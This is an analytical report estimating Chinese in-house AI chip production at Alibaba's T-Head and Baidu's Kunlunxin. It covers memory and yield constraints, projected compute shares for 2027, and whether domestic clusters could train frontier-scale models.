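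Brokers have been better at counting past shipments than at forecasting future ones. Bernstein's estimate of Huawei's 2025 shipments was only 14% below IDC's. But brokers' 2026 revenue forecasts for Kunlunxin would require much higher prices per card if it shipped at the pace in IDC's figures.

State media tend to present chip figures as progress towards self-sufficiency. Ma, writing for the state-owned China Daily, cited "sources close to Alibaba" for the claim that T-Head had shipped "several hundred thousand" chips. Alibaba soon gave its own figure of 470,000, which supported the claim, but the phrase was vague enough to fit 300,000 too. The article's market figures came from IDC and are as reliable as IDC figures published elsewhere.

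Advocates of US export controls have an interest in making Chinese production look small, which suggests that the controls work, and smuggling look large, which supports stricter enforcement. In 2025, CFR called 800,000 Huawei chips that year a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimates, but IDC later counted 812,000. CFR's assumption of 2 million for 2026 looks aggressive, since Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half. CFR's low expectations for 2025 don't undermine its wider argument, because it calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power.

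The smuggling figures show less sign of bias. The 2024 estimate that ChinaTalk used came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), which favours tighter controls, but Epoch later estimated 169,000 smuggled chips, compared with 136,000, after adding evidence from indictments. A bigger concern is that some of the people reporters interviewed were Chinese resellers, who had chips to sell and described banned chips as easy to get.

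Nvidia has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that export controls handed a $50 billion market to Huawei, and that argument is more convincing if Huawei looks strong. Nvidia's audited accounts are more reliable than its executives' remarks about market share.

### What each kind of source can be trusted for

The ranking below puts sources higher if someone is liable for a wrong number or if outsiders can check how the compilers produced it.

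| Rank | Source | Trust it for | Don't rely on it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audited accounts and listing documents | Revenue, and unit sales where the company reports them | Who uses the chips |
| 2 | Licence and customs records | What officials approved or traders declared | Deliveries, or goods that smugglers misdeclared |
| 3 | Company announcements and earnings calls | Cumulative shipments, usually as a minimum | The mix of models, or how many chips the parent kept |
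| 4 | Market trackers such as IDC | Ranking designers and following changes between periods | Compute, owners, or which Nvidia models reached China |
| 5 | Research groups that publish their methods, such as Epoch AI and ChinaTalk | National compute, with a range | The holdings of a single Chinese firm |
| 6 | Brokers and other analysts | Rough counts of past shipments | Forecasts |
| 7 | Advocates, state media and reports citing unnamed people | Leads to an order, a plan or a better source | Quantities that nobody else has confirmed |

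## How fast can the supply of in-house chips grow?

In-house chips will probably supply between 50% and 70% of the AI compute that Alibaba adds in China in 2027, up from about 46% in 2026. The low end doesn't require T-Head to make more compute than it did in 2026. Alibaba's access to Nvidia chips is shrinking, so T-Head's share can rise even if its output falls. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the main limit on T-Head's output.

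### From wafer to finished chip

Making an AI chip takes four steps, and the tightest one limits output:

1. A foundry, or contract chip factory, prints logic dies on silicon wafers. These dies do the arithmetic.
2. The foundry tests the dies and discards the faulty ones. The fraction that works is the yield.
3. A memory maker stacks memory dies on top of one another to make HBM.
4. A packaging company mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a base with dense wiring that connects them.

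US export controls limit the first step by keeping the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Epoch AI expects SMIC, China's leading foundry, to remain at the 5 to 7 nanometre class until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

The shortage is worse for large chips because their yields are lower. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a 12% yield.

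Designers split large chips into smaller dies because this uses less wafer per working chip. By the formula, a 400 mm² die would yield 35%, so a working pair would use about 2,300 mm² of wafer, compared with about 6,400 mm² for a single working 800 mm² die. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the 950, and Epoch thinks yield was the likely reason.

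Packaging is less of a problem because China has large, experienced packaging companies, but a failed package can still waste good logic dies and memory. Epoch assumes that 80% of Ascend packages work.

### Who makes Zhenwu and Kunlun chips

The evidence is much better for Kunlun than for Zhenwu, because engineers have taken several Kunlun chips apart.

| Chip | Reported manufacturer | Evidence |
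|---|---|---|
| Kunlun 1 | Samsung, for both logic and packaging | Firm: joint announcement and teardown |
| Kunlun 2 | TSMC, for logic | Firm: teardown |
| Kunlun P800 | Samsung and a Chinese company, for packaging; logic unconfirmed | Firm for packaging only |
| Kunlun M100 | Chinese companies throughout | Weak: trade press |
| Zhenwu 810E | Unconfirmed | None that names the chip |
| Zhenwu M890 | A Chinese foundry, perhaps SMIC | Weak: press and analysts |
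| Zhenwu V900 | Unpublished | None |

The Kunlun 1 and Kunlun 2 entries come from TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlun I SoC Digital Floorplan Analysis* and *Baidu Kunlun II A2S1CAXGA SoC Packaging Quick Look Analysis*. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) found two versions of the P800 package, one from Samsung and one from a Chinese manufacturer. The two versions are pin-compatible, so Kunlunxin can use either in the same system.

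Samsung may also make the P800's logic dies, but the evidence is thin. Zafar's *Samsung Hits 80% Yield on 4nm Process* relays a Korean press report that names Baidu as a Samsung foundry customer. The article's headline refers to a 4-nanometre process, but its text refers to an 8-nanometre one.

Reports on Alibaba's chips are even less certain. *Alibaba develops new AI chip as China seeks to cut reliance* (Goreja, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Chinese manufacturer made a new Alibaba chip, while TSMC had made an earlier one. The new chip was still in testing in August 2025, when T-Head was already shipping chips in volume, so it may not have been the 810E. *Alibaba Reportedly Develops New AI Chip To Counter NVIDIA's Uncertainty* (Zuhair) suggests that the new chip may use SMIC's 7-nanometre process.

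According to ServerNews' *Alibaba представила ИИ-ускоритель Zhenwu M890, который втрое быстрее предшественника*, Alibaba's chips use processes that Chinese factories can run without US-controlled lithography machines, but Counterpoint Research questions how many chips SMIC could make for Alibaba. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils powerful AI chip to drive global data centre expansion* said it was still unclear whether Alibaba worked with SMIC.

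Changing foundries would probably reduce output at first. Engineers must redo a chip's physical layout for the new process, and a new product usually starts with a low yield. Moving to a less dense process also makes the die larger. If a 400 mm² die grew to 800 mm², each wafer would hold half as many dies, and at the defect density in Epoch's example the number of working dies per wafer would fall by more than 80%. Splitting the die into smaller ones would recover some of that loss.

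If Kunlunxin moved from Samsung to a Chinese foundry, it would avoid the risk of US rules cutting off its foreign supplier, but it would have to compete with Huawei for capacity.

### Why memory may run out first

Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei identifies HBM as the main limit on Ascend production in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips with 880,000 H100e of compute, compared with 23 million H100e for Nvidia. That is less than 4%, and Epoch reached the total by adding up Huawei's memory sources:

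| Ascend chip | Memory source | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The design of the 950PR also suggests that HBM is scarcer than logic dies, because the chip has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei would have had little reason to accept this if it could get enough HBM.

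Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million 16 GB stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch expects them to use up what remains of them in 2026. After that, they will depend on Chinese production, smuggling and slower kinds of memory.

Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its compute output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

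Epoch's forecast for 2026 may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Epoch also assumes memory is the tightest limit through 2028. If logic dies or packaging run short first, its figures for Chinese-supplied output would be upper bounds. DIGITIMES lists low yields and unstable HBM supply as constraints on Chinese designers but does not rank them.

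On Epoch's figures, the limit would start to shift by 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply would narrow from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times, so more memory alone would not close the gap.

### What that leaves for T-Head and Kunlunxin

T-Head and Kunlunxin face the same shortages and have lower priority, though the comparison with Nvidia doesn't show how many chips they can make. Tao's *Chinese GPU industry* (2026) relays reports that China allocates advanced manufacturing capacity centrally, with Huawei first, followed by companies including Cambricon, T-Head, Sugon, Moore Threads and MetaX. Tao doesn't name a source for the ranking. Kunlunxin isn't on the list, but the list may be incomplete.

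Epoch assumes a similar order of priority for memory. Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, and all of XMC's. Baidu, Alibaba, Cambricon and others compete for the rest.

These figures are enough to estimate T-Head's portion. In 2026, XMC's output, which Epoch models as a tenth of CXMT's, and Huawei's 75% share of CXMT's HBM together supply 240,000 chips with 96 GB each. CXMT's total is therefore about 27 million GB. Epoch assumes a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. With that delay and steady growth between the year-end figures, wafer starts for 2027's chips are about 4.3 times those for 2026's. T-Head made 37% of the cards that IDC counted for the four leading Chinese designers after Huawei in the first half of 2026, so its share in the table is 37% of the memory left after Huawei's.

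| Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's total | 27 million GB | 116 million GB |
| Portion left after Huawei | 25% | 30% |
| Memory for all other designers | 6.8 million GB | 35 million GB |
| Memory for T-Head | 2.5 million GB | 13 million GB |
| M890s it would supply, at 144 GB each | 17,000 | 89,000 |

The 2027 figures would be higher if CXMT's yield improved, as Epoch expects, but still well below T-Head's recent output of roughly 330,000 cards a year.

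T-Head has avoided this limit so far by using older memory. Its 810E uses HBM2e, which made up most of the foreign stockpile. If each card uses six 16 GB stacks, the 405,000 cards T-Head shipped between January 2025 and June 2026 used at least 2.4 million stacks. Epoch assumes that companies other than Huawei got only 20% of the stockpile, or 2.6 million stacks, and Cambricon and Kunlunxin needed some of those too. T-Head may have obtained more than that assumption allows, but it is unlikely to have much left.

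The M890 suggests that T-Head has found another source of memory. If a third of the 190,000 cards it was on course to ship in the second half of 2026 were M890s, they would need about 9 million GB, more than three times T-Head's estimated share of Chinese HBM for the whole year. T-Head hasn't named the M890's memory, so it could be smuggled HBM, older stock or a slower type like the one in Huawei's 950PR. Or T-Head may have shipped far fewer M890s.

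### What Alibaba and Baidu plan

| Chip | Planned date | Published details |
|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu M890 | On sale at scale since August 2026 | 144 GB of memory |
| Zhenwu V900 | Mass production in the first quarter of 2027, large clusters in the second | 216 GB; three times the M890's performance |
| Zhenwu J900 | Third quarter of 2028 | None |
| Kunlun M100 | Ready for volume production by the end of 2026 | For inference; slightly less HBM than Nvidia's H20 |
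| Kunlun M300 | Early 2027 | For training and inference of very large models |

Alibaba's dates come from 中财网's transcript of the November earnings call and from TechRadar, which reports that T-Head moved the V900 forward by two quarters. The Kunlun dates come from Baidu's announcements, and World Journal's *對標Nvidia H20 百度崑崙芯首度展示純中製AI晶片M100* narrows the M300's date to early 2027.

The V900 schedule is tight. TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026) reported in August that T-Head expected to finish its next chip's design and begin production in the second half of 2026. If the V900 takes the eight months that JPMorgan estimates an Ascend takes to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, V900 clusters running in the second quarter of 2027 would need wafers started by about October 2026. Wafers started after April 2027 would mostly become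 chips in 2028.

T-Head's claim that the V900 triples the M890's performance also calls for caution. Tripling the M890's estimated rating would give about 1.8 H100e, or 3.6 petaflops at 8 bits. Huawei gets 1 petaflop from about 800 mm² of logic in the Ascend 950, so at the same density the V900 would need about 2,900 mm², more than three times the roughly 850 mm² limit for a single die. T-Head may have a denser design, use more dies or have measured the tripling on a particular workload. Until T-Head publishes the chip's speed, a rating of 1.0 H100e is safer, about the same as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 960DT.

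Kunlunxin faces the same memory problem, but less has been published about its supply. World Journal reports that the M100 uses an entirely Chinese supply chain and relays an unconfirmed claim that Kunlunxin has orders for more than 320,000 cards. That is about three times as many as it was on course to ship in the second half of 2026. Filling those orders with P800s, which have 96 GB each, would take about 31 million GB of HBM, nearly as much as CXMT is likely to leave for all designers other than Huawei combined in 2027.

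Wu told investors in November that T-Head will probably supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips only after 2027. Alibaba expects a difficult period until then. It would reserve its best chips for its own model development and a few close partners, according to Yicai Global, and would buy more chips from other Chinese designers for inference.

Wu also warned that Alibaba might cut its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032 and reduce capital spending somewhat. Wu cited changes in government policy on compute across several regions, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. At the same time, Alibaba plans to invest more in its Chinese supply chain, and expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

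HK01 reports that Wu expected compute in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, and that the new US rule on overseas data centres would affect next year's products. Alibaba forecasts that its cloud revenue will grow 30% to 45% in its next financial year. Cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64% in the September quarter. Wu's warning supports the view that T-Head can't quickly replace foreign chips.

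### Alibaba's new compute in 2027

The projection below starts from the central estimates for 2026 and counts only chips that Alibaba owns in China. Both 2027 cases count each M890 as 0.61 H100e and each V900 as 1.0 H100e, and assume that 80% of T-Head's output goes to Alibaba's data centres.

The constrained case limits T-Head to the 13 million GB of Chinese HBM estimated above, split evenly between the two chips. That is enough for about 45,000 M890s and 30,000 V900s. Alibaba buys as many Ascends as in 2026 but no H200s and half as many other Nvidia cards.

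In the optimistic case, T-Head ships 330,000 cards, the same number as in 2026, but 230,000 are M890s and 100,000 are V900s. Alibaba also doubles its purchases of other Chinese chips. T-Head's cards would require about 55 million GB of memory, more than four times the constrained supply, so T-Head would need large amounts of smuggled HBM, slower memory or a much bigger share of CXMT's output.

| Compute added at Alibaba, H100e | 2026 | 2027, constrained | 2027, optimistic |
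|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head chips | 67,000 | 46,000 | 192,000 |
| Ascend and other Chinese chips | 36,000 | 36,000 | 72,000 |
| Nvidia chips | 44,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | 92,000 | 274,000 |
| **In-house share** | **46%** | **50%** | **70%** |

In the constrained case, T-Head supplies 31% less compute than in 2026, but the in-house share rises by four percentage points because Nvidia supplies over three-quarters less. If Alibaba could still buy as much from Nvidia as in 2026, the in-house share would drop to 37%. If it received all 75,000 H200s that the US approved for it, the share would be 28%, although Alibaba would add far more compute.

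Purchases of Nvidia chips will probably fall. Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to drop to about 8% in 2026, according to Global Times, but by IDC's count Nvidia still shipped 34% of the cards in the first half. A new export deal could reverse the decline.

The 2026 baseline also depends on the M890. Without any M890s in the second half, T-Head's share for the year would be 36%, and the increase in 2027 would be larger. If the V900 delivered the tripling Alibaba claims, the optimistic share would be 76%.

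Alibaba's total stock of AI compute changes more slowly. If Alibaba retired no chips, in-house chips would supply about 35% of the stock at the end of 2026 and between 38% and 50% a year later. The stock would grow by 26% in the constrained case and 77% in the optimistic one. Alibaba's cloud revenue growth forecast of 30% to 45% is closer to the constrained figure, but revenue also depends on prices, leased capacity and services that don't use AI chips.

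Neither case reaches the "vast majority" that Wu expects after 2027. If that means 90% of new compute, and Alibaba keeps buying 46,000 H100e a year from other companies, T-Head would have to supply about 414,000 H100e, more than twice the optimistic figure for 2027. Wu's plan to buy more Chinese inference chips would raise that requirement, unless Wu was counting only training chips.

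## What do the estimates imply for training frontier models in China?

Baidu and Alibaba can train sizeable models on their own chips, but not yet on the scale of the largest American models. In 90 days, Baidu's cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800s could do about 5% of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run with a widely cited estimate. A cluster of 30,000 T-Head M890s could do about 8%. The in-house shares of 50% at Baidu and 30% at Alibaba are a poor guide to how large a model each company could train, because they count chips regardless of where they are or how they are used.

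### Why an in-house share is not a share of training capacity

In a large training run, all the chips work on the same model. Each one processes a slice of the model or the text, calculates how the model's internal values should change, and swaps results with the other chips before starting the next batch. Chips that finish early have to wait. Epoch AI explains in its analysis of Huawei that with tens of thousands of chips, communication takes up more of the time and the arithmetic units spend longer idle. Slow memory also leaves the arithmetic units in each chip waiting for data.

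A broken chip can stop a whole training run, which engineers then restart from the last saved copy. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 10,000 would lose a chip about every 4.4 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 about every 26 minutes. Weaker chips make these interruptions more frequent because a run needs more of them. In 2025, Epoch AI judged China's domestic chip supply too small for frontier training, partly because the chips were split among many developers and had a high defect rate.

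Inference is much less demanding than training. A small group of chips answers each request, so a company can spread the groups over several sites, and a failure interrupts only a few users. Different chips can also handle different parts of a request. Huawei designed its Ascend 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei's 950DT, which has faster memory, is better at generating the answer.

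A Zhenwu card that Alibaba rents to a carmaker counts as much toward its in-house share as one in a training cluster, but Alibaba can't use the rented card to train its own models.

T-Head has been improving the links between chips, which training needs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (2026), up to 128 M890s can work as one system, with 800 GB/s of bandwidth per chip, and more than 1,000 V900s will be able to, with 1,200 GB/s per chip. Nvidia's B200 has 1,800 GB/s. Larger groups partly make up for slower links, because less data has to cross the even slower network between groups.

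### How much training a cluster can do

The computation in a training run is a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the cluster reaches over the whole run. The estimates here assume 30%. Even on matrix multiplication alone, which is close to the best case, H100s reached only 70% to 75% of their 16-bit peak in SemiAnalysis tests cited by Epoch AI. Waiting for data and restarting after failures lower utilisation further.

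Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. Baidu's cluster has 30,000 P800s with a peak 16-bit speed of 345 trillion operations a second, so it could do:

30,000 × 345 trillion × 0.30 × 7,776,000 = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 20% utilisation the result would be 1.6 × 10²⁵, and at 40% it would be 3.2 × 10²⁵.

Alibaba hasn't published the size of its largest T-Head cluster. Its known clusters of 810Es have 10,000 cards each. The central estimates for the second half of 2026 give Alibaba about 50,000 M890s, so a cluster of 30,000 is plausible but would take more than half of them. The table also includes two V900 clusters that don't exist yet, and assumes that a V900 is as fast as an H100.

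| Cluster | 16-bit speed per chip (trillions a second) | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Zhenwu 810Es | about 200 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| 30,000 Kunlun P800s | 345 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 5% |
| 30,000 Zhenwu M890s | 600 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 8% |
| 100,000 Zhenwu V900s | 989 (assumed) | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 46% |
| 500,000 Zhenwu V900s | 989 (assumed) | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 230% |

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known run. Developers no longer disclose much about their biggest models, so larger runs have probably happened since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and projects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest in 2028.

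The Baidu cluster's output looks much larger next to the compute used to train Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance trained Doubao-pro with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cluster could match in about three months. Matching Grok 4's training compute would take the cluster five years. Matching it in 90 days would take about 620,000 P800s, more than twice the number of Kunlun cards Kunlunxin has shipped since the start of 2024.

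The M890 could do better than the table shows if Alibaba trains mostly with 8-bit numbers, which the chip supports. It could then perform up to twice as many operations a second, and the 30,000-card cluster would reach about 17% of Grok 4.

Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu gave 500,000 cards as the maximum cluster size when he presented the V900 for frontier training, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Group unveils AI chip to drive global data centre buildout* (2026). TechRadar treats this as a limit on how far the design can scale, since nobody has built such a system. It would need almost as many cards as T-Head had shipped in total by May 2026. If each card drew 700 watts, like an H200, the chips alone would need 350 megawatts.

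### Which models have developers trained on in-house chips?

Chinese developers have only recently begun training large models on Chinese chips of any kind. Epoch AI's data on notable Chinese models includes 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024, and over 90% of them were trained on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

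Claims about training on in-house chips are hard to compare because "training" can mean several things. Pre-training builds a model from an enormous amount of text and most needs a large, tightly linked cluster. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adjusts an existing model. It often needs far fewer chips, and some methods spend much of their time generating answers, which is inference. Post-training alone can also be enough for a new release. The Chinese developer Zhipu kept the same base model for its GLM-5.3 and credited most of the improvement to post-training, according to Global Times.

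| Claim | Chips | Did it include full pre-training? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba trained smaller models, from early 2025 | T-Head | Unclear |
| Baidu tested training new versions of Ernie, 2025 | Kunlun P800 | Unclear |
| M890 systems "supported" Qwen3.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, 2026 | T-Head | Probably not |
| Alibaba is training its next Qwen model, November 2026 | T-Head | Unclear |
| ByteDance trained its Seed-OSS models, released in 2025 | Chinese, maker unnamed | Yes, according to a ByteDance manager |
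| Meituan trained a one-trillion-parameter model, 2026 | 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Apparently |

The two 2025 claims come from a report by The Information, which cited four people familiar with the matter. According to RCR Wireless' summary, *Alibaba, Baidu start using own developed chips*, both companies still used Nvidia chips for their most advanced models. Three people who had worked with Alibaba's chip considered it comparable to the H20. Chips of that speed suit smaller models.

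Alibaba's November 2026 statement is stronger because Wu made it to investors on an earnings call. Wu said that Qwen was already training its next-generation model on T-Head chips and that Model Studio was running inference on Chinese chips, according to the transcript from 中财网. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) interprets this as extending T-Head's role to both training and inference. But Wu didn't say how many chips were involved, which T-Head model was used, or whether the whole training run used T-Head chips.

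The model in training that Wu referred to is probably Qwen 4.5 or Qwen 5, because Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max three days earlier, according to IT之家. Alibaba expects those models to have 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion for Qwen4-Max. The V900 won't enter mass production until early 2027, so the in-house chips available for training are the 810E and the M890. Even if Alibaba used all 50,000 of the M890s it is estimated to have received, they would do about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or 14% of the compute used to train Grok 4.

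Wu's other remarks suggest that Alibaba hasn't yet moved all its training to T-Head. He expected the new generation of T-Head chips to be fully able to train ultra-large models in the first quarter of 2027, according to 时代财经's *吴泳铭：2027年后阿里绝大部分新增AI芯片将由平头哥和国产芯片供应* (2026). He also predicted that Alibaba, its partners and its customers would eventually do nearly all their pre-training and post-training on Chinese chips. It seems most likely that T-Head chips are now doing early pre-training runs or part of the work on the next Qwen, and that Alibaba plans to use V900s for its largest runs.

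The Global Times claim about the M890 is weaker, because "supported" could mean only that the chips run the finished models. Moonshot doesn't say in the report that it trained Kimi K3 on them.

Meituan, a food-delivery company, would have the most impressive result on Chinese hardware if its claim is right. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question. If the 50,000 chips were as fast as Ascend 910Cs, they could do about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, so there are at least enough of them for a serious pre-training run. The model wouldn't count towards any in-house share, because Meituan isn't known to have designed the chips.

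### Does inference on in-house chips free Nvidia chips for training?

In-house chips could help frontier training even if companies use them only for inference. If Baidu runs inference on Kunlun chips, it can move its Nvidia chips to training. ByteDance and Tencent planned a similar split, using Huawei chips for inference and keeping their Nvidia chips for training, according to Epoch AI.

How much this helps depends on which Nvidia chips become available. A firm would gain little by moving its H20s to training, because they suit inference better. The useful chips are the A100, A800 and H800. The table uses the central estimates of each firm's holdings and assumes the firm could use all of these chips in a single 90-day run.

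| | A100s, A800s and H800s, in H100e | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 13,000 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 6% |
| Alibaba | 43,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 20% |
| ByteDance | 60,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 28% |

Alibaba's old Nvidia chips would provide more than twice as much training compute as 30,000 M890s. This partly supports the substitution argument, but these figures are upper limits. The oldest A100s are due for replacement, and the H800 has slower links than the H100. The chips are also spread across data centres built at different times, and cloud customers rent some of them. Combining A100s and H800s in one run would also cause delays, because the faster chips would often wait for the slower ones.

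Growing demand for inference weakens the argument further. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day in March 2026, up from about 100 billion at the start of 2024, according to the head of China's National Data Administration. The figure appears in *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute. In-house chips free Nvidia chips only if the supply of in-house chips grows faster than demand for inference. Otherwise, the in-house chips serve the added demand and the Nvidia chips keep doing the same work.

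Tencent's president expected the US rule on renting chips abroad to slow the company's next model. This suggests that substitution hasn't freed enough of Tencent's Nvidia chips in China to make up for losing access to rented ones.

Alibaba plans a different substitution for 2027, in which its best T-Head chips go to training first (陈, 2026, *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年*). In the constrained projection for 2027, T-Head adds 46,000 H100e to Alibaba's data centres. If all of it went to one run, it would do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, roughly as much as Alibaba's old Nvidia chips would.

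### Training on rented chips abroad

Renting clusters abroad has offered Chinese firms a much faster way to reach frontier scale than using in-house chips. Oracle's cancelled lease to Tencent covered 100,000 chips. If they were B200s, a 90-day run at 30% utilisation would have reached 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training compute. The lease would have provided about three times as much compute as all the T-Head chips in Alibaba's data centres in mid-2026.

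ByteDance may have had access to even more. SemiAnalysis estimates that ByteDance's largest joint cluster with Oracle, in Southeast Asia, could have grown to about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the full cluster could do about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is similar to the estimate for the largest 2026 model, although ByteDance probably uses much of the cluster for inference and recommendations.

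The in-house estimates cover only chips that firms own in China, so they exclude compute overseas. ByteDance could train a frontier model in Malaysia while its in-house share stayed at zero.

The US rule restricting such rentals makes in-house chips more valuable to Alibaba but doesn't make them easier to produce. Fong's *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* describes manufacturing, packaging and software as formidable obstacles. Tencent executives expect the restrictions to increase research and investment in Chinese chips over the long term, but the rule could cut off rented compute within months.

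### Will domestic chips close the gap by 2028?

On the November call, Wu told investors that "domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global, and predicted that Alibaba's cloud growth would probably return to more than 50% in the second half of 2028 as the supply of Chinese chips expanded. T-Head's roadmap and the planned expansion of Chinese memory production are also reasons for optimism about supply.

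Chinese developers might also manage with less compute than American ones. BOFIT cites an Epoch AI comparison that puts Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones, although American companies spent about ten times as much on data centres in 2025. But Chinese developers achieved this largely with Nvidia chips, including rented and smuggled ones, so it doesn't show what they could do with Chinese chips alone. The US government also accuses Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of using American models illicitly to develop their own, which Beijing denies. If the accusation is true, part of their progress depends on other companies' training runs.

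In the pessimistic case, total compute limits frontier training no matter how good T-Head's chips become. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as China supplied to it in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. CFR argued that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia sold China at most about 160,000, or about 5% of that number, before it halted shipments.

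There is the same gap between the largest data centres. Huawei's Horinger site, the largest known AI data centre in China, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100e by early 2028, but it also found that the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months. If that continued, Horinger would have about 3% of the largest site's capacity by then.

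Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies AI chips and export controls, made the most specific forecast of how much compute China would gain in 2026. The median was 320,000 B300-equivalents (about 800,000 H100e), with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000 (375,000 to 1.5 million H100e). The forecast covers chips that Chinese companies buy or make, but not compute they rent. The table compares the forecast with what happened, in H100e.

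| Source of compute | Grunewald's forecast for 2026 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of Nvidia H200s | 480,000 | 80,000–160,000 |
| Huawei Ascends made in China | 200,000 | 580,000–880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends that proxies had made abroad | 120,000 | unknown |
| Total | 800,000 | 780,000–1,160,000, if the unknown part matches the forecast |

The lower Huawei figure is twice the low estimate for its first-half shipments, and the higher one is Epoch's forecast of its 2026 production. The higher figure may include some Ascends that belong in the row below, so the total could be slightly too high. The total also leaves out T-Head and Kunlunxin, whose 2026 shipments should add about 140,000 H100e.

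Grunewald's total therefore looks about right, or somewhat low, but the mix of chips was very different from the forecast. Grunewald forecast that legal H200s would supply 60% of the new compute, and they probably supplied between 7% and 20%. Ascends made up most of the difference. This is good for Chinese chipmakers but less good for training, because an H200 has faster memory than an Ascend and runs Nvidia's mature software.

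Grunewald also calculated that 320,000 B300-equivalents could train about six models on the scale of Grok 4 at once. At 30% utilisation, fewer than four such runs could finish in 90 days. Finishing six would take 145 days, or 90 days at almost 50% utilisation. The chips would also have to be in six large clusters, but in practice dozens of companies share them and use many for inference.

Whether compute or its concentration is the limit depends on the size of the run:

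| Training run | FLOP | H100e needed for 90 days at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 217,000 |
| Largest 2026 run, as estimated on LessWrong | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 564,000 |
| Largest 2028 run, as forecast on LessWrong | 2 × 10²⁸ | 8.7 million |

China already has enough compute for a frontier training run of 2026 size. ChinaTalk estimated in April that the country has 1.8 million H100e, more than three times the 564,000 such a run needs. No Chinese company is known to have that many in one place, so the obstacle is concentrating the chips, which a state-backed effort to pool them could in principle overcome.

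Pooling would not be enough for the expected 2028 run, which would need about three times all the compute that ChinaTalk estimated China could use in April 2026, including chips abroad. Even if the run were twice as long, at 180 days, it would still need 4.3 million H100e.

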